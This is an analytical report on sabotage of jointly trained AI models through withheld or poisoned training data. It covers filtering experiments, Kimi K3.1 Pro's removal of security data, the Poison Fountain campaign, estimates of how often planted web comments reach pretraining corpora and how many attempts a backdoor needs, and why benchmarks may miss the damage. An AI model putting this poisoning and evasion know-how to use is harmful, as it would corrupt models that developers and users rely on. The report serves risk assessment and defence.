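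In one set-up, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best time to train on the code was just before the drop. After the drop, each step changed the model too little, and if the code came much earlier, the rest of training had time to overwrite what the model had learned from it. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained a model to retrieve web pages from memory, likewise found that the model retained an item best when the item came late in training but the learning rate was still high enough for the model to learn it.

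Late data therefore gives a member more influence than its share of the total tokens suggests. But withholding text only late in a run leaves earlier learning in place. Rathi and Radford tested this by starting their medical filter partway through training, in models with up to 521 million parameters. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. A member that supplied good data for pretraining and then withheld a subject would probably do much less damage than one that withheld it from the start.

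The same timing could help a consortium recover. If the partners find replacement reports before training ends, they can probably make good use of even a small supply by adding it while the learning rate is still fairly high.

### What a single member can withhold

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the entire training corpus, which limits what the results show about sabotage. A member controls only its own contribution, so every relevant document from another member has the same effect as one the filter missed.

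Even a few such documents can greatly weaken the effect of filtering. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When the filter missed even 1% of the Spanish text, the model was much better at Spanish than when the filter missed none. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some medical tokens and also found that a small increase in errors made their filter much less effective.

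In the running example, 60% of the text on cyber defence would remain even if the member withheld everything, so withholding would act as an extremely leaky filter. The large effects in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much the member could damage the model's knowledge of cyber defence as a whole. They are a better guide to subjects that only one member covers, such as the control systems of its own power grid. Even there, the experiments on children's stories may exaggerate how much a few remaining documents help, because Spanish stories repeat the same common words, while specialised reports often contain facts that appear nowhere else.

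The experiments also mostly removed knowledge, not skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while behaviours such as writing toxic text do not depend on precise knowledge. Investigating an intrusion requires both facts and general reasoning, so withholding reports might reduce a model's performance at investigation less than its score on a factual quiz about past attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two related questions as unsolved: whether removing one subject can seriously harm performance on another, and whether a model can develop a filtered ability from the harmless data that remains.

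A consortium would also struggle to repeat these comparisons on its own model, because it would need the text that the member withheld to build a matched control. It could instead train small models with and without a similar archive from another source. That would estimate how much such an archive improves a model, but it would not show that the member had one to contribute.

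## Observations of released models and real data pipelines

Developers occasionally make this kind of comparison with a full-size model. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported how much the model's hacking ability fell when the company removed security material from the later stages of training. The model has around three trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as any language model in the filtering experiments. However, Moonshot ran the tests itself and disclosed little about its data.

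### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3, which it released in July, much more training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Most of the added training was reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the public version and kept the general coding tasks.

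To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot also tested a version trained without it. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack. To succeed, the exploit had to achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

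| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The removal cost 9.5 points. The unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points over K3, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

The removal's true effect on performance is uncertain. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it had 21, the score was two tasks lower with the removal, a difference that chance could easily produce. Counting the best of three attempts may also understate the gap. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single attempt would succeed about 54% of the time without the removal and 43% with it.

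### Why the removal cost so little

Moonshot removed data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro could still use whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was also much less effective when applied from partway through training.

Writing an exploit also requires general skills that Moonshot continued to train, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding out why a program crashed and trying another approach when the first one fails. Its filter probably also missed some relevant material, because ordinary code collections contain many bug fixes and discussions of memory errors. Finally, the test supplied the source code and a hint, so the model had to remember less.

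Better programming alone probably does not explain the result. On Moonshot's internal benchmark of long coding tasks, the released K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 and K3 scored 55.95, a difference of about five points, while the exploit score rose by almost 48. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that some useful security data remained or that the training improved an ability that exploits especially need, such as persistence.

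Moonshot says it retained the model's general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the reported comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions covers only exploits. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Severe damage to its coding is therefore unlikely, but it could still have lost a few points, since there is no score for the unfiltered version.

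The result suggests that a saboteur would struggle to weaken a broad skill by withholding data, especially since a member controls far less of the data than Moonshot did. However, exploit writing may be unusually hard to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

The same result shows how easily a loss can go unnoticed. The released model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. A consortium with only those two models would see a large improvement and have no reason to suspect that the score could have been higher. Moonshot could measure the shortfall only because it had the unfiltered version, which was roughly a matched control.

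Later testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to reach this level, although neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

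### The gap in Kimi K3

In a joint assessment in July, the UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the original K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular general benchmarks but far below them in hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had not said this weakness was deliberate.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for steps such as making the program crash, and its highest level is arbitrary code execution. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also includes GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The American models' ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models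 by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 sometimes did much better than its average. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven.

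The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their overall rating of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, compared with none in ExploitBench. The tests used different software, and Moonshot's included a hint. A consortium that relied on one such test could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the damage to a field.

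### Did another model's filter cause the gap?

One proposed explanation for K3's uneven scores is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. The Decoder suggests that Fable's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits, because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they were measuring abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through a public service.

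If this is right, K3 is a real example of a skewed mixture that nobody intended to be harmful. A member of a joint project could cause the same problem by contributing text from a commercial model without realising which subjects that model refuses to discuss.

An ordinary delay could also explain the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, gives six months as a median guess for K3's overall lag. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. A model released in July with a lag of four to seven months would match models from just before those jumps, so it would look especially weak at hacking even if nobody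 had filtered its data.

Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 solved several limited tasks involving cryptography, browser exploits and memory errors. In open-ended research on real software, K3 made progress but produced no verified successes. Irregular attributes the gap between K3 and the best closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. Filtered training data could contribute to the lower reliability if it lacked examples of long attacks, but so could weak planning in general.

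K3 also lagged far behind the leading models in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and a filter on hacking requests would not explain that. AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimate open models, so measurement error could account for some of the hacking gap, but a slight error would not explain the difference between scores of 32% and 76%.

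The K3.1 Pro result is further evidence against the distillation theory. Additional training raised the score on Moonshot's test from 33.3% to 81.0%, even though Moonshot had removed security data from the training data. A shortage of hacking examples therefore cannot have been the main obstacle on that test, unless the filter missed a great many of them. It may still have been the main obstacle on ExploitBench, where the tasks were different.

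The main causes seem more likely to be delay and poor reliability on long tasks than filtered outputs, though distillation may have contributed. Outsiders can't check this directly because Moonshot has not disclosed K3's pretraining datasets, as NVIDIA notes on its model page. Members of a consortium would at least have access to their own training records.

### Poison Fountain

Some people openly try to damage AI models through web data. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links to faulty data in their pages. Crawlers, the programs that collect web text for AI companies, may follow the links and download the data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project promises a practically endless supply. A member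 told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement with similar aims.

Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and leaves open how many websites will take part and how easily AI companies can filter out the code. The plan's publicity is a weakness, because a company could download the same material to build a filter.

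Syntax checks would miss logic errors, but the faulty code would be diluted by an enormous amount of working code for the same tasks. Earlier experiments suggest that varied errors do less harm than consistent ones, and that a finished model such as GPT-4o can tolerate fine-tuning in which a quarter of the code examples are wrong. A web campaign would struggle to corrupt that share of all programming text, though it might do so for a little-used programming language or tool.

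### How much planted web text reaches the training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in website comments would end up in a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many open corpora. To avoid harming real websites, they edited archived copies, replacing existing comments with their own passages, which averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

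They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The first was 3.4%. The second was 71.9%, because the software that turns a web page into plain text sometimes discards comments. The third was 5.5%, because rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750.

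The filters rejected these pages mostly because of the kind of page they were, not because of the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The method of planting mattered more. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data because the extracted text did not include the advertisements' content.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. That rate includes pages with no comments, which an attacker could skip. Among pages with comments, the rate is about 4%, so roughly 6,300 attempts would be enough. These figures assume sites would accept the posts, but some have protections against automated comments that the researchers could not see in archived pages. They also depend on one set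 of filters.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether rewriting web text with a language model, as some developers do, would remove the poison. Rewriting eliminated gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived in a meaningful form. A consortium that rewrites its data might therefore remove the obvious garbage but keep subtle errors, which would now be better written.

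### What the planted text did to models

To measure the effect on models, the team wrote passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the results for the largest model.

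| Share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Planting one token in every 100,000 shifted the preference between the two companies by 11 points, and planting one in every 1,000 shifted it by only 19. The smaller amount may have worked because little of the ordinary training text compares the companies as directly as the planted text does.

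Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, even though the tuning data contained no passages meant to correct the bias. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept less than 15%. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, by contrast, further training on unrelated geography text did not remove the false capitals the models had learned. This may be because their models received far more false text, and received it after pretraining.

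The experiment measured only a preference between companies. A model can learn to favour Boeing and still answer engineering questions as well as before, so these results do not show how much web text an attacker would need to weaken a skill.

### How a member's contribution differs

A member hands over its documents directly, so they only have to pass the filters. Complete, well-written reports should pass more often than pages full of comments. If the filters kept even half of a member's documents, each one would be more than 350 times as likely to reach the training data as a passage aimed at a random web page. The one-half figure is only an illustration, because no experiment has established the real survival rate for a member's data.

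A member of a joint project can also target the joint model alone, because the member's contribution goes only into that model. Text planted on the public web may enter any model whose developer collects it, including the attacker's own.

Direct contributions, however, are easier to inspect and trace, because the partners receive a limited collection from a known member and can ask how that member produced it. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest defences such as treating comments differently from a page's main text, giving less weight to sites that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These are mainly attempts to recover information about the source that a consortium could demand from its members.

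A member could try to avoid that scrutiny by planting its text on the web and letting the consortium collect it. Web pages made up 38% of ROOTS, so this could be possible in a joint project too. The member would gain anonymity but lose most of its control over what reached the model. The partners also could no longer assume that faulty material on a subject came from one of them, because a protest group or an unrelated government could have planted it.

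## Case reports of sabotage by states and insiders, and their incentives

There is no confirmed public case of a state weakening a shared AI model through the data it contributed. The closest precedents come from nuclear weapons design, cryptography and one company's AI research. The truth took between a few weeks and 26 years to emerge in these cases, and one long-standing suspicion was almost certainly wrong.

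### Operation Merlin

In 2000 the CIA tried to slow Iran's nuclear programme by giving it faulty designs. The agency supplied a Russian scientist with "realistic but ultimately flawed nuclear plans" to pass to Iranian officials, according to the US appeals court ruling in *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (Fourth Circuit, 2017). The US government (2015) argued in a court filing that it had very few other ways to disrupt the programme.

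The scientist, code-named Merlin, described the delivery at the trial of his former CIA handler, Jeffrey Sterling. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that the plans were for a firing set, a component of a nuclear weapon. The CIA had left them incomplete and inserted dozens of hidden errors, hoping that Iran would spend years on a device that could never work. Merlin took them to Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and left them in a mailbox when nobody answered the door. Iran never replied. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officials considered the mission a success, but it is unclear whether Iranian engineers ever used the plans.

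Accounts differ on how well the CIA had hidden the errors. According to Courthouse News, the journalist James Risen wrote in a 2006 book that Merlin and his case officer had doubts because the flaws seemed too obvious. Prosecutors said Risen was wrong, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Government calls three former and current CIA officers to testify* reports that one CIA officer gave contradictory evidence about what Merlin knew of the blueprints. If the flaws were obvious, Iran may have received useful plans with a few mistakes to correct. Anyone who supplies subtly wrong training data takes a similar risk, because the data looks credible only if most of it is right.

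The operation became public through a leak. Risen told the CIA in April 2003 that he knew about it, three years after the delivery, and the FBI began looking for his source that month. Although the operation had been closely guarded, prosecutors did not charge Sterling until December 2010, more than seven years later. He denied being the source, and the evidence against him was largely circumstantial, such as records of short phone calls. A jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld all but one of the convictions.

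The false plans may also have misled people the CIA had not targeted. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA sting against Iran's nuclear program could prompt IAEA reassessment* cites a Bloomberg report that the disclosures might lead the IAEA to re-examine its findings on Iran. In a joint project, false reports could mislead anyone who used the pooled documents for other work.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones. The method relied on two fixed constants, and outsiders could not check how the NSA had chosen them.

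In 2007 Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. An eavesdropper with that number and a short stretch of the generator's output could predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Cryptographers call such a hidden weakness a backdoor, though it involves no AI training. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that the NSA had kept the number.

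The doubt lasted until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Specialists now treat the backdoor as a fact, for example in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) and *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023). In January 2015 an NSA official called the agency's support for the generator "regrettable", according to an Ars Technica report cited by the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Nobody has published the secret number itself, so the case for a backdoor rests on the leaked documents and the mathematics.

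### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied numbers for an American digital signature standard that NIST published in 2000. The standard uses elliptic curves, equations whose solutions provide the arithmetic for the signatures. To limit the designers' freedom to pick a weak curve, the procedure derived each curve from a seed, a starting number that a scrambling function turned into part of the equation. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could still have tried many seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve. The NSA did not explain where its seeds came from (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026).

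The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, who recalled deriving the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He could not remember the exact words, and he died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the seeds' origin. The prize would triple if the winners gave it to a nonprofit (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*).

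In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found the answer and donated the prize. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the NSA had used an ordinary random-number generator, started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd it tried after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to check the claim.

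This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves the NSA few choices. Even if the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after that second, it had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves using 70 bits of freedom, or about a trillion times as many options.

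Valsorda lists 21 seeds that pass every known test, but only 10 of them appear in the published standards, for reasons that remain unexplained. He suggests that a software bug may have rejected about half of the valid seeds. His estimate of 30 bits already allows for these rejections.

### Why the NSA's record was not enough to go on

Dual_EC_DRBG and the curves both looked suspicious at first because they depended on unexplained numbers from an agency with a motive to weaken them. The suspicion was correct for Dual_EC_DRBG but probably wrong for the curves, so a motive and a missing explanation were not enough to distinguish sabotage from poor record-keeping.

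Suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG had stronger support than suspicion of the curves because Shumow and Ferguson had described exactly how its backdoor would work, while nobody had found a weak class of curves that the NSA could have aimed for. Valsorda reports that specialists had no serious concerns about the curves even before October 2026, partly because decades of research had found no such weakness. Partners who suspect a member of a joint project could similarly ask whether they can identify particular documents that would produce the weakness they see.

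The NSA generated the curve seeds years before NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, but Cook notes that the backdoor in that generator gave people a reason to distrust the seeds. Partners who caught a member supplying false reports on one subject would probably start to doubt its sound contributions too, including earlier ones.

Valsorda offered the bounty partly because false suspicions had damaged confidence in a sound system. The NSA could have prevented much of this damage by keeping the short program that produced the seeds. An honest member of a joint project could similarly protect itself by recording how it selected and processed its documents.

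### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on social media had claimed that the attack affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it said the intern had tampered with code in June and July because of a grievance over the team's resources. It also sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. According to the company, the intern denied responsibility.

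Most of the public account therefore comes from ByteDance, which had reason to play down the damage. Only weeks passed between the interference and a dismissal, much less time than in the other cases. ByteDance controlled the computers and the staff accounts, and interference with running code disrupts experiments as they happen. Members of a consortium would have far less access to the systems on which a partner prepares its data.

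The case also shows that bad data may not reflect a member's policy. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks by insiders moderately likely, and list personal grievances and recruitment by foreign intelligence services among the possible motives. An employee of a national archive could falsify documents for either reason without the government's knowledge.

### Why a member might harm a model it uses

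The NSA could weaken Dual_EC_DRBG without exposing itself as much as other users, because only someone with the secret number could exploit the flaw. Data that degrades a model's capabilities involves no such secret, so a member that contributed it would need another reason to expect its partners to lose more than it did.

A landlocked state would lose little if a joint model were poor at naval engineering, while a partner with a large fleet might lose a lot. But a landlocked state is unlikely to supply 40% of the text on warships, so it would have little power to do this damage. The more plausible saboteur is a state with enough experts in a field to manage without the model's help. Even that state might suffer from its partners' weakness, for example if an attack on a neighbour's power grid caused blackouts across the border.

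A state with a private national model would lose even less by sabotaging the joint one. Training a model from scratch is expensive, which is one reason to join a consortium, but a member could instead withhold its records on a subject, take a copy of the joint model and train that copy on the missing records. The filtering experiments suggest that this repair would need little computing power. Only the saboteur would have the text for it.

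This plan would require the member to have a copy of the model's parameters, so a consortium could obstruct it by running the model centrally and giving members access only through a service. The member would also have to withhold data rather than supply false data, because correcting falsehoods can leave hidden damage, as it did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments.

Deniability might tempt a member with a reason to cause harm, because the member could say that its records were poor or too sensitive to share. But Banerjee and Aarne note that the risk of getting caught restrains states, since exposure harms their diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation. The partners can also reduce a member's role or stop relying on its data without proof of intent. The history of the curve seeds suggests that even an honest member could face years of distrust without proof of wrongdoing.

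### A model of competitors who train together

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to study participants who want an accurate model for themselves and poor ones for their rivals. The setting is federated learning, in which participants keep their data on their own computers. Each calculates numerical updates from its data and sends them to a central server, which uses them to adjust the shared model. A participant can corrupt its updates while keeping an accurate model for itself.

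In the simplest version, N participants try to estimate an average. Each sends the average of its own data to the server, which then returns the average of all the messages. Participant i receives the reward:

Rᵢ = (average squared error of the others) − λᵢ × (own squared error)

The number λᵢ measures how much the participant values its own accuracy compared with harming the others. At λᵢ = 2, it values its own accuracy twice as much as harming them.

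Suppose one participant adds random noise of size α to its message. Because it knows what it added, it can subtract the effect from the server's answer, so its own error does not change. If the others trust the answer fully, each one's squared error rises by α²/N². The participant therefore gains from adding noise however much it values its own accuracy. The others can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but as long as the noise is finite, they do best to give the server's answer some weight. A rival can then always gain by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues proved that the game has no equilibrium in which every participant's manipulation stays finite, so cooperation breaks down.

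They restored honesty with payments. Each participant pays a penalty of C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the server divides that money equally among the others. A participant that adds noise now gains α²/N² from its rivals' errors but pays a net penalty of Cα²((N − 1)² − 1)/N². Honesty is its best choice, provided that the others are honest, if:

C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

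C must exceed 1/3 with three participants, but only 1/35 with seven, the number of countries that launched EFAI. The method cannot work with two participants, because both messages are always equally far from their average, so the payments cancel out.

If everyone is honest, each participant's expected payment is zero. With seven participants, joining is then better than working alone if λᵢ is above about 0.19. A participant that cares much less about its own accuracy than about harming its rivals would do better to stay out and deny them its data.

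Dorner and colleagues also tested the payments on two small neural networks, one that recognised handwriting and one that judged the sentiment of tweets. In each test, a third of the participants could add noise. They gained from adding noise when there was no penalty, but with a large enough penalty, their best choice was to add almost none. Honest participants lost little in the handwriting test. Even when the penalty was four times what was needed to deter heavy noise, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 on average, while heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042.

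### Applying the payments to a joint model

The payments work only if participants value money and model quality on the same scale, and a state might not put a price on a partner's weaker cyber defence. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues proposed that the server return a less accurate answer to any participant whose message looks suspicious.

They later found an error in this second proposal while using a language model to help check their proofs. A participant that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when the answer gets worse, so it can add unlimited noise. The proposal works only if every participant intends to use the shared result at least a little. A state with a strong private model might not, in which case threatening it with a worse copy of the joint model would not deter it.

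A member of a joint project cannot simply subtract its bad documents from the finished model, the way participants in this game subtract their noise. It has to use the damaged model, repair its copy or build another. Sabotage therefore leaves the saboteur worse off than Dorner and colleagues assume, and a member that values its own accuracy highly may have no reason to attempt it.

The penalty would be hard to apply to documents. Updates are lists of numbers, so the server can measure how far each one is from the average, but there is no equally simple measure for a library of incident reports. The penalty would also fall unequally on honest members. The expected payment of zero depends on the participants' data differing only by chance, but members of a consortium specialise. A state that held the only good archive on power-grid attacks would be far from the average because its data was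 unusually valuable, and a distance penalty could make it pay for sharing that archive. Withholding the archive might bring its contribution closer to the average.

### How likely is sabotage by a state?

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and weapons development does not yet depend on AI. States have usually directed sabotage at military technology or critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become central to both, and consider sabotage plausible in the near future. They base this judgement on past behaviour and give no numerical probability.

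The hacking abilities of models released in 2026 weaken the argument that AI matters too little to attack. However, Banerjee and Aarne are writing about sabotage between rivals, whereas a consortium member would be sabotaging its own partners. Some of those partners may be its military allies, which gives it more to lose.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare. Banerjee notes that the most successful operations may never become public, because victims are reluctant to reveal them and attackers have no reason to. One known case he cites is Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. A sabotaged joint model could likewise score well on benchmarks and falsely reassure its users.

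### The law on data sabotage between states

International law does not clearly forbid one state from corrupting another's training data. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully poison data that China uses to develop AI. They say they are not advocating such an operation.

Corn and Jensen think poisoned data is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits with narrow exceptions. It might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters that are the other's to decide. That depends on what the attacker intends to achieve. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right, that could be coercion. They conclude that a carefully limited operation might avoid breaking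 either rule, because international law does not prohibit sabotage or espionage as such.

Their analysis concerns secret operations against a rival's data, so it may understate the duties partners owe one another. A consortium's founding treaty could require members to contribute data in good faith, disclose known defects and allow inspections. Deliberately supplying false data would then break the treaty even without force or coercion. Withholding data would be a breach only if the treaty specified what each member had to contribute, and such terms would be hard to write for archives the other members have never seen.

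## Measurement studies: would benchmarks show the damage?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that benchmarks make sabotage relatively easy to detect. The statistics of testing support this for losses of 20 points or more across a whole field, but a loss of 5 points, or a larger one confined to a subfield, could easily go unnoticed on the tests developers normally use.

### A model with no undamaged twin

The clearest evidence of damage would come from a matched control, a second model trained the same way but without the suspect data. A consortium that spends most of its budget on one training run cannot afford another, so it has to look for a regression by comparing the model's scores with those of an earlier model or with predicted scores.

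A new model usually differs from an earlier one in size, data and training method, so a change in score has many possible causes. New models also tend to improve, which can hide a loss, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Predictions often come from scaling laws, formulas that extrapolate from small models to a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models with up to about a billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 13 billion. The error was 4.3% of the true score on MMLU, but on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP it was 9.2% and 23.6%. For a model that scores 70%, an error of 9.2% is about 6 points. The average of all 30 benchmarks was easier to predict, with an error of 2.3%, but a loss in one field is hard to see in an average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that benchmark scores closely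 followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

Sabotage can go unnoticed even when the prediction is accurate. Engineers normally train the small models on the same data as the large one. If that data is harmful, it lowers the small models' scores too, so the formula predicts a low score for the large model, and the large model matches it. To get an undamaged baseline, the engineers would have to train the small models on data they trust, which they may not have in the suspect member's speciality.

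Forecasts from the early part of a training run have the same weakness. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. The network's average error across 66 tests was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law. But if bad data is present from the start, the early scores already reflect it, so this method is better suited to detecting harm that begins partway through training.

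A model's scores in other fields provide another baseline. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. Predicting hidden scores from the rest gave a median error of 4.6 points.

This approach suits targeted sabotage, because good scores elsewhere would raise the expected score in the damaged field. But honest developers' models also have uneven strengths, and inconsistent testing adds to the error. A score can move by 1 to 3 points when a test is repeated, and by more than 5 when the testing software changes.

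### How large a loss must be

Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. A different set of 500 equally suitable questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.020, or about 2 points

When two models each have this standard error, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 2.9 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The real gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, or 8 points, to give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

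Comparing the models question by question makes the test more sensitive. The same questions are usually hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is typically about the same as that of a single model's score. That reduces the smallest detectable gap on 500 questions from about 8 points to under 6.

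The table applies the same calculation to other tests, assuming scores near 70%. It shows how large a real gap must be, in points, for each test to detect it 80% of the time.

| Number of questions | Comparing overall scores | Comparing question by question |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 28 | 20 |
| 500 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 14,042 (the size of MMLU) | 1.5 | 1.1 |

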